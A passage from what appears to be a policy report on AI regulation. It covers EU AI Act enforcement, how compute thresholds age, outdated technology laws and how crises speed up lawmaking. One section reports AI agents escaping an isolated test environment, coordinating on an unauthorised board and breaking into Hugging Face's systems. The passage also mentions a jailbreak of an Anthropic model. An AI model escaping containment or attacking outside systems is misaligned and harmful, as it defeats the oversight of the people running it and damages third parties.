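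The developer of a new model gets no such grace period and must meet the duties from the day the model reaches the EU market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. The duties include keeping technical documents, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. If a model may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

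Most models at the frontier in late 2026 reached the market after the cut-off, so the transition rule should cover few of them. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify if it counts as a new model.

It can be difficult to decide whether a model counts as new. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover models that can generate language and were trained with over 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. A company might therefore release a much improved version in 2026 and argue that it is still the 2024 model, which, like other older models, has until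 August 2027 to comply. Outsiders would find this hard to check because companies rarely disclose which run a product comes from, but the Commission could ask.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, access the model to test it, and order the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

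The Omnibus gave the Office further powers over AI systems, the products that people use, where the same company makes both the product and the model behind it, as with most popular chatbots. The Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, question its staff and order it to preserve data. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Office can use these powers to enforce the bans and the labelling rules now, and the high-risk rules once they apply.

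The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its advisory panel of 60 independent experts first met only shortly before enforcement began.

The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports. A week later the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak (2026) adds in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that the requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

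Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked about safety and security, including independent testing of models and how developers monitor them after release. It did not name the recipients, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to the 30 or so companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

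The companies probably had to answer. Agence Europe reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that such requests would become mandatory in August. The Act also lets the Commission fine a model developer that ignores one. The letters' title, "Simple request for information", leaves some doubt, because the Omnibus's separate rules for AI systems let a company decline to answer a "simple" request. The Office can still fine it for a misleading reply. But these letters concerned the companies' duties as model developers, and the rules for models contain no such exception.

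If the company's answer were unsatisfactory, the Commission could test the model itself or open a formal investigation. Before imposing a fine, it would have to send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The company could then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel it or change the amount.

The Commission has reasons both to hurry and to hold back. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, a group of researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, thought that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait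 for a major incident. But most of those companies are American, and when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

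The Digital Services Act gives a rough idea of how long a first AI Act fine might take. The Commission enforces that law against the largest online platforms, whose duties began in late August 2023. It opened a formal investigation into X that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025, 27 months after the duties began. This was the first fine under the law. The Commission would issue its first AI Act fine to a model developer around November 2028 if it took as long from the start of its enforcement powers. It could move faster in a simple case like Ofcom's against 4chan, such as one where a company refused to hand over documents or publish its training summary.

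## Technology laws overtaken by the systems they regulate

A law can become enforceable on schedule and still fail to address the systems that matter by then, because it was written for older ones. Usually only part of the text fails. A definition leaves out a new kind of system, an assumption about how people use the technology stops being true, or a number becomes outdated. Numbers are the easiest to correct, and most proposals for regulating frontier AI depend on one, the amount of computation used to train a model.

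### Definitions that missed the new system

In its April 2021 draft of the AI Act, the European Commission sorted AI by use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have faced strict duties, and a company selling a spam filter almost none. This works as long as each product has one purpose, but a general-purpose model can have thousands. The same model can rank job applicants in one product and write advertisements in another, and the company that trained it may know about neither. Under the draft, the company selling the hiring tool would have had to answer for a model it did not build and could not easily inspect.

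A common account is that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, exposed this gap. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that its popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, replies that critics had spotted the gap more than a year earlier, and he gives this sequence:

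| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | The Future of Life Institute and others warn in a public consultation that the draft has no answer to general-purpose AI |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, then chairing the Council, suggests that such AI may need its own treatment |
| 2022 | France, the next chair, proposes separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Late 2022 | The Council's position includes some duties for providers of general-purpose systems |
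| June 2023 | The Parliament's position adds a set of tiered duties for the models themselves |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk |

Uuk works for the institute that gave the early warning and helped shape these provisions, so he has a reason to tell the story favourably, but other records support his dates. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source* also traces the first provisions to late 2021, and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* confirms that the Council's text of December 2022 covered general-purpose AI. Legislators might not have gone as far without ChatGPT. Uuk himself says it made the problem politically impossible to ignore, and the Parliament's tiered duties came only afterwards.

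The Act passed slowly enough for legislators to make the repair. If it had taken the first-reading average of 17 months, it would have been finished in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, probably with weak duties for general-purpose models or none, and the EU would then have had to amend it. Even so, the repair took 28 months from the first warning to the political agreement, and the Commission could not penalise a breach of the new duties until five years after that warning.

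China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, acted earlier and had to write new rules sooner. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, it issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Companies had to tell users when content was synthetic and label it. In May 2023 the regulator adopted a second set of rules, on generative AI services. These took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after it issued the first set.

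Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, calls China's deep synthesis rules a striking example of rapid obsolescence, because they could not deal with the effects of mass adoption and even their vocabulary was out of date. This overstates the failure. The rules' definition of deep synthesis already included software that generates text and holds a dialogue, so it would have covered a Chinese ChatGPT. The 2023 measures also rely on the earlier rules for labelling. The earlier rules mainly lacked duties suited to a service that millions of people would soon use for answers. The regulator could add such duties in months because it did not need a vote in the legislature.

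### An assumption about email that expired

Almost nobody now defends how the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 treats old email. Investigators need a warrant, which a judge grants only on evidence of a crime, to read an email that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older email, they can use a subpoena if they notify the customer at some point, and some subpoenas don't need a judge's approval in advance.

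The rule made more sense with the technology of the time. Messages waited on a central computer until users dialled in by modem and downloaded them. Storage was expensive, so providers kept little. Kerr, in *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act*, explains that Congress therefore saw live wiretapping as the main threat to privacy and worried less about stored messages. McCutcheon (2024), in *Impractical and Unconstitutional*, traces the 180 days to the legal idea of abandonment. Congress treated old email much like a letter left at the post office for a year, which its owner has probably given up.

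Then storage became cheap, and people now leave years of messages on their provider's computers because they want to keep them. Investigators can learn more from that archive than from a live wiretap. Kerr concludes that the Act's structure is "exactly backwards" for modern networks.

Congress has had several chances to correct the rule. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that investigators in a fraud case had used the Act unconstitutionally when they obtained 27,000 emails without a warrant. In 2013 Elana Tyrangiel conceded for the Justice Department that there was "no principled basis" for treating older email differently (Tyrangiel 2013, *Acting Assistant Attorney General Elana Tyrangiel Testifies Before the U.S. House Judiciary*). In April 2016 the House voted 419–0 to require a warrant for old emails too (Shackford 2016, *House Passes Bill Requiring Search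 Warrants to Access Your Old Emails*). The bill never became law, and neither did its versions in the Congresses before and after.

One obstacle was disagreement over what should replace the 180-day line. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission and other civil agencies objected to a simple warrant rule because they cannot obtain warrants, so the rule would have cut them off from email held by providers. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* shows that Congress changed the section in ten different years between 1988 and 2018 without removing the line. Forty years after the Act, the line was still in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a copy that includes laws passed by the current Congress.

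According to the Congressional Research Service, Senator Patrick Leahy complained when he introduced the 1986 Act that existing privacy law was "hopelessly out of date".

### Export limits on computers

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, because their armed forces might use them to design weapons. The government measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This figure describes raw speed, not how well a machine performs a particular job, according to GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls*.

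Computers improved so fast that ordinary office machines kept approaching the export control limit. The president revised the controls four times between 1993 and February 2000, according to a GAO official's Senate testimony, *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000). A December 2000 GAO report and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) recorded further increases in the limit.

| Date | Licence required above, in MTOPS |
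|---|---|
| Before February 2000 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| Announced February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers, 12,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose about 15-fold in two years, doubling roughly every six months. The president could make these changes without a new law, but a 1997 statute required a report to Congress justifying them. The statute also gave Congress six months to review any change to a related limit, above which exporters had to notify the government of a sale. With limits doubling that quickly, a new notification limit could be too low by a factor of two before it took effect.

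In a 1999 report, the government acknowledged that computers in the newly freed range had important military uses, such as aircraft design and submarine detection, but argued that they were too widely available to control. Johnson complained that officials had based this judgement on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on actual sales.

The unit of measurement, MTOPS, also failed, because buyers could link many small computers, none of which needed a licence, into one powerful system. GAO called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure for this reason. The president could update the licensing threshold, but raising it did not stop buyers from linking smaller computers.

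### How compute thresholds age

AI laws use a similar number, called a compute threshold. It is based on the total number of calculations used to train a model, whereas MTOPS measured how many a machine could perform each second. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations. US bills often use 10^26, ten times as many, which was the figure in President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

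Legislators like this measure because they can apply it early. A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that companies renting out computing power bill by the hour, so they can work out how much a customer has used. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls a compute threshold the most effective filter available before training, though only a proxy for the model's abilities.

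The proxy weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train. If a given level of ability takes C operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C / r^t

Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations today, and the number needed to match its performance falls by a factor of three each year. Two years later, a developer could match it with 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The new model would fall below the 10^26 threshold and be only just above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

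Estimates of r vary widely. *Certified Safe* cites research in which the requirement fell by half about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in the computation required | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time until the model needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
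| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A compute threshold starts to go out of date before the law that sets it can be enforced. EU negotiators settled the AI Act's text in December 2023, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to fine developers, 32 months later. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would have fallen about 18-fold in that time. Matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in December 2023 would then have taken only about 5 × 10^23.

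How long a fixed compute threshold stays useful depends on its purpose. If legislators want to cover the most capable models, it could keep working, because the largest developers keep spending more and will probably stay above it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that the computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from around 2010 to the end of 2023. The companies with the most computing power are also the most likely to build transformative AI first. But if legislators want to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the same threshold may stop working within a few years, once smaller developers can train such models while staying below it.

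A fixed compute threshold can also catch too many models, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described 10^26 operations as above the frontier. A month later, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), two public models were above that threshold and about 30 were above 10^25. The paper projects a median of 81 models above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306) by the end of 2028. Each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would then have four or five models above 10^25 to cover, although one developer may account for many of them. *Certified Safe* warns that such growth would make an approval system slower and less reliable.

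### Computation after training

Models also use computation each time they answer a question. Developers increasingly let a model work through many intermediate steps before answering, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A training threshold does not count this computation. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, and then lets it use 100 times as much computation on each hard problem. The model may solve problems that used to require a much larger one, even though its training computation has not changed.

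*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only the compute used in pre-training, leaving out even the refinement that follows. On this view, the threshold is a first filter, and evaluators then test the models above it, with added refinements and tools, to find out what they can do. This works for models above the threshold, but a model just below it may never be tested, and such a model can be more capable as developers gain more from later techniques.

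*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) rejects these thresholds, calling the 10^26 figure arbitrary and easy to surpass. It adds that few companies publish their training totals, so outsiders have to estimate them. The estimates it collects put GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 operations and Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. The criticism is fair if a threshold is the only test of which models are dangerous, but weaker if it only determines which models officials should examine first, the role that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* also suggests.

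### Powers to change the number

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or add other benchmarks, through a delegated act, which it adopts under powers in an existing law. Parliament and the Council do not have to pass a new law, but they normally have three months to object and can extend that to six. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for strict limits on training, praises this procedure as a way to revise thresholds quickly.

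The Commission can also classify a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities match those of larger models, and its panel of independent experts can alert it to candidates. This power is more useful for regulating an efficient model, because officials can use it without lowering the threshold for everyone. But they must first notice the model, and the AI Office is short of people who could test it.

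More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but the know-your-customer paper notes that better defences in society would be a reason to raise it. A power to raise the threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, can spare small companies as computing gets cheaper but cannot cover efficient models that fall below it. The legislature could instead write a yearly reduction into the law, but it would have to guess the size because estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The history of the export limits suggests another risk, which is that companies wanting a looser limit have the sales forecasts and technical data officials need, while few people on the other side do.

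Repeated cuts would also run into a practical limit. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. A chip that performs 10^14 operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^21 in a year of continuous work. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today and that requirement falls threefold a year, it would reach the chip's yearly total in about nine years. At sixtyfold a year, it would take about two and a half. The real wait would probably be longer, because this estimate ignores other obstacles, such as the chip's limited memory.

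### Broad laws that lasted

Laws that have outlasted several generations of technology are usually technology-neutral, which means they describe a kind of conduct or harm rather than a particular device. In 1938 Congress amended the Federal Trade Commission Act to ban "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *FTC v. Wyndham* that the ban on unfair practices could cover a hotel chain whose poor computer security had let hackers steal customers' card details.

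Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from their defective products, has adapted similarly. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York court held a carmaker liable to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel collapsed. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed.

The email cases allow a more direct comparison, because a narrow rule and a broad one applied to the same messages. The 1986 Act's 180-day line failed, while the Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable searches", which dates from 1791, let the court in *Warshak* protect email. The Supreme Court applied the same ban to phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Some broad terms in the 1986 Act have also lasted. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have applied the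 Act to text messages, private Facebook posts and YouTube videos, none of which existed in 1986.

These examples probably make broad laws look better than they are, because people remember the ones that lasted and forget those that courts narrowed or officials never used. Nobody knows exactly what a broad law requires until a court decides. The 1986 Act gives more protection to email in "electronic storage", and courts have disagreed for years over whether a message is still in electronic storage once its owner has opened it. *Warshak* came 24 years after the Act, and it binds federal courts in only four states. McCutcheon argues that *Carpenter* has since made the 180-day rule unconstitutional everywhere, but the Supreme Court described that decision as narrow and has not ruled on the email rule.

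The Federal Trade Commission had similar trouble. Hackers first broke into Wyndham's systems in 2008, the agency sued the company in 2012, and an appeals court ruled in 2015. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the agency's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because its requirement of "reasonable" security was too vague to enforce. The agency also generally can't fine a company for first violating the 1938 ban on unfair practices. An AI developer that released a dangerous model might therefore face years of argument over whether its conduct was unfair, and then only an order not to do it again.

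The EU's 1985 product liability law used the broad term "product" but left unclear whether it included software. Its replacement, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI.

The AI Act combines a 10^25 FLOP compute threshold with a broad duty to reduce systemic risks, and leaves the details to the Code of Practice. Uuk's main argument for this design is that officials can update the Code without amending the Act. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft the Code, and more than 20 companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so the Commission may still have to argue in court about what the broad duty requires of them.

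Whether a law should set a numerical threshold or a broad duty depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. If a legislature fixed a compute threshold in December 2026 and efficiency improved threefold a year, the threshold would be out by a factor of about five by mid-2028. Courts might not yet have decided their first case under a broad duty enacted at the same time. By October 2032, Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system, the threshold would be out by a factor of about 600, and courts would have had nearly six years to work out what the duty meant.

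## What crises speed up and what they do not

After a disaster, Congress can pass a law in a few weeks that might otherwise have taken years. A crisis does much less to speed up the rules that companies need before they can comply. In the six US cases below, officials were using emergency money and powers within a month of getting them, but most of the new duties on companies took one to four years to take effect after the president signed the law. There was an AI shock in July 2026, and Congress had passed no law in response by early December.

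### From shock to working rules

The table gives the number of days from the shock rather than from the first draft, so the figures are not lead times. Choosing which event to count from takes some judgement. Sarbanes-Oxley, a law on company accounts, came 240 days after the energy company Enron went bankrupt but only 35 days after a second fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom, became public.

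| Law | Shock | Signed | Days from shock to law | Main working step | Days from law to that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act | Michigan closes its banks, 14 February 1933 | 9 March 1933 | 23 | First banks reopen, 13 March 1933 | 4 |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Doctors report deaths from a new medicine, 11 October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | 257 | Most of the Act takes effect, 25 June 1939 | 365 |
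| Patriot Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Banks must verify who their new customers are, 1 October 2003 | 705 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron files for bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | 30 July 2002 | 240 | Large companies must report on their financial controls, 15 November 2004 | 839 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (the bank rescue) | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 | Treasury first puts money into banks, 28 October 2008 | 25 |
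| Dodd-Frank Act, on financial regulation | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | 21 July 2010 | 674 | Just over half of the required rules are final, July 2014 | About 1,460 |

In early 1933 Americans were rushing to withdraw their savings. Michigan's governor closed the state's banks to protect one in Detroit, but that spread the panic (Silber 2009, *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*). Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country the day after he became president. Treasury staff had already prepared the emergency banking bill under his predecessor, Herbert Hoover (Greene, *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*). Congress received it on 9 March and passed it that evening, before many members could read it.

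The haste left gaps in the plan. Silber quotes another economic historian's verdict that "there were no standards for judging which banks should reopen." He argues that the plan worked anyway because the Federal Reserve promised the reopened banks unlimited currency, which amounted to full insurance for their depositors. By the end of March the public had returned about two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn. The Act, which many members of Congress had not read, also helped to take the United States off the gold standard.

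The 1938 drug law had already been before Congress for more than four years when the shock came. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, describes how food and drug companies weakened the bill in committee while most newspapers, whose advertising income it seemed to threaten, barely reported it. In 1936 the bill came close to passing, but the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise on which agency should police advertising.

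In September and October 1937, more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of a useful drug. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which the law did not require. The FDA could seize the medicine only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

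The deaths changed what the law required. Cavers thinks the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. After the disaster, Congress added a clause that barred companies from selling a new drug until they had given the government evidence that it was safe.

It is less clear how much the deaths sped up the vote. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, says the public outcry propelled the bill through Congress. Cavers, who had helped draft the first version and admits he is biased, thought some new law had nearly always been likely. By his account, a separate law settled the dispute over advertising in March 1938. Even after the deaths, apple growers persuaded a House committee to add a form of court challenge that the agriculture secretary thought would make the law unworkable. The deaths probably hastened a bill that was already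 closer to passing than it had been in 1936.

Most of the Act was to take effect a year after Roosevelt signed it. Two days before that date, an act of the U.S. Congress (1939) postponed several provisions, mostly on labelling, to January 1940, and allowed some older printed labels until July 1940. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules at almost as late a stage. But the Act's new-drug clause had applied from the day of signature, and the FDA already had inspectors to enforce it. Within two months of the signing, according to FDA's *Part III*, the agency was identifying drugs too risky to sell without a prescription.

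The two laws of 2001 and 2002 also had fast and slow parts. Investigators could use most of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers at once. Congress gave regulators a year to write the rules on checking bank customers, but banks did not have to comply for almost two years. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, chief executives had to start certifying their companies' financial reports within 30 days. Companies did not have to report on their financial controls for more than two years, because regulators first had to write detailed rules and auditing standards.

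The bank rescues worked quickly because the laws mostly let the government act directly. In 1933 officials chose which banks could reopen, and in 2008 the Treasury bought shares in banks. A duty on companies usually takes longer, because someone has to decide exactly what the companies must do and give them time to prepare.

The FRONTIER Act's audits and risk plans are among these slower duties. Roll Call reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would also give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a model's shutdown. The department could in principle use that power soon after the vote, but it would still need people who could tell which model to shut down.

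### Dodd-Frank's missed deadlines

Congress set hundreds of deadlines to speed up rulemaking under Dodd-Frank, and the law firm Davis Polk counted how many the agencies missed. The table draws on its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

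| Date | Deadlines passed | Rule still not final | Share | All required rules that were final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 221 | 136 | 61.5% | 123 of 398 |
| July 2013 | 279 | 172 | 61.6% | 158 of 398 |
| July 2014 | 280 | 127 | 45.4% | 208 of 398 |
| July 2016 | 271 | 61 | 22.5% | 274 of 390 |

The later percentages understate how many deadlines the agencies missed. Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only while the rule remained unfinished (InvestmentNews, *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary*, 2011), so a rule that came out three years late no longer counted. The number of deadlines that had passed hardly changed after July 2013, so the agencies missed about six in ten of them. After six years they had not even proposed 80 of the 390 rules.

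Agencies fell behind partly because many deadlines came close together and the same few financial regulators had to write most of the rules. Many of the rules were due by the law's first anniversary, and InvestmentNews reported a projection that agencies would have missed 131 deadlines by then, 105 of them in the previous three weeks.

A frontier AI law would need far fewer rules than Dodd-Frank, which covered everything from mortgages to derivatives, so the Patriot Act and Sarbanes-Oxley are better guides to how quickly it would bind. Their slower duties took about two years to bind. But regulators had already supervised banks and company accounts for decades when those laws passed, and no US agency has that much experience with frontier models.

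The agencies took about four years to finish half of the Dodd-Frank rules, close to the average for the rules in GAO's 2009 sample. GAO measured from a different starting point, but the comparison gives no sign that the worst financial crisis in 70 years made rulemaking faster than usual. But an emergency can help an agency justify an interim final rule.

### Why some crises produce laws quickly

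The political scientist John Kingdon's widely used theory, from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), is that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of each other. Specialists may work on a proposal for years while nobody in power is interested. Occasionally a disaster draws attention to the problem when the political mood is favourable, and a "policy window" opens for whoever has a proposal ready. The window often closes soon, so people who begin drafting after the disaster may finish too late.

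Most of the fast laws built on an existing draft or plan. Treasury officials had outlined a bank rescue in April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers failed. The Justice Department had asked Congress for some of the Patriot Act's powers in the 1990s. A Senate committee approved the core of Sarbanes-Oxley a week before WorldCom disclosed its fraud. According to Ballentine, a bill to tighten the 1938 drug law was already pending when the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, and Congress passed it in 1962.

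Existing agencies could begin the work under all six laws, even where Congress also created a new body. Voters could also see the harm. Leaders of both parties usually agreed that Congress had to act, and the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1 and Sarbanes-Oxley by 99 to 0. The 2008 rescue was less popular. The House rejected it on 29 September, despite support from both parties' leaders, and passed it four days later, after share prices had plunged.

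Dodd-Frank met fewer of these conditions. Nobody had a comprehensive bill ready when Lehman Brothers failed, and only a few Republicans voted for the final text. The law took 37 times as long to pass as the rescue that followed the same bankruptcy.

### Crises that Congress did not answer

All six of these crises led to a law, so we can't use them to estimate how often crises do. In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen personal data on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. Congress held several hearings and members introduced data-security bills, but no general federal law followed. The clearest change was a provision in a May 2018 banking law that let people freeze their credit files for free. Few people could trace a loss to the theft. The two parties also disagreed about whether a federal data law should override state laws,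 and they now disagree about the same question for AI.

Congress responded differently to two similar school shootings. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Obama supported a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers, and 54 senators voted for it the following April, six short of the 60 it needed. In May 2022 another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Senators from both parties negotiated a narrower law, and President Biden signed it 32 days after the shooting. The harm was equally visible in both cases, but 15 Republican senators voted for the second bill.

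Even narrow attempts in Congress to regulate the technology industry have fallen apart over the years, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it, but Congress did little to follow up.

### The Hugging Face breach and what followed

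MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. More than 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Days since OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Response |
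|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | Members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 24 August | 34 | A House Democrat asks for language on containing AI in the FRONTIER Act |
| 9 September | 50 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI |
| 29 September | 70 | President Trump and six technology chiefs sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | 71 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue" AI agents |
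| 4 December | 136 | Congress has passed no law in response |

The investigation and the hearing gathered information but bound nobody. Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing.

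Under the accord, internal and external auditors would assess the safety of the companies' AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the accord relies mainly on voluntary measures but could lead to later regulation. The companies could agree to it quickly partly because it gave no agency the power to penalise them.

As with the drug law in 1937, legislators tried to add what they had learned to a bill that already existed. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to cover containment and hoped a committee would take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The revision Lori Trahan was preparing in November would widen safety incident reporting. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models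 with little human involvement.

A lack of draft bills was therefore not the main problem. The breach was alarming, but it caused no known deaths, and most Americans had no dealings with Hugging Face. Congressional leaders disagreed about whether Congress should act. Senators at the hearing were also divided over China. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, said that China would not pause if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked.

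These obstacles may weaken. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier. But in early December legislators had still not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

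It is also too soon to count the breach as a shock that led to no law, because three of the six laws in the first table took longer than 136 days to pass. Congress would pass an AI law in early April 2027 at the pace of the 1938 drug law, or in May 2028 at the pace of Dodd-Frank.

A scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China broke on 29 October and has moved Congress closer to a vote on export limits, for which several bills already existed. The Commerce Department could act without Congress, and on 16 November it issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

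### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The executive branch had already shown in June how fast it could intervene. Early that month President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners. The order also directed security agencies to develop a classified way of testing such models.

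About two weeks later the administration went further and imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the head of Amazon had told the Treasury secretary about a "jailbreak" in Fable 5, a way round the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, and the administration imposed the controls after Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawal. Anthropic could not block foreign users in real time, so it removed public access for everyone, including Americans.

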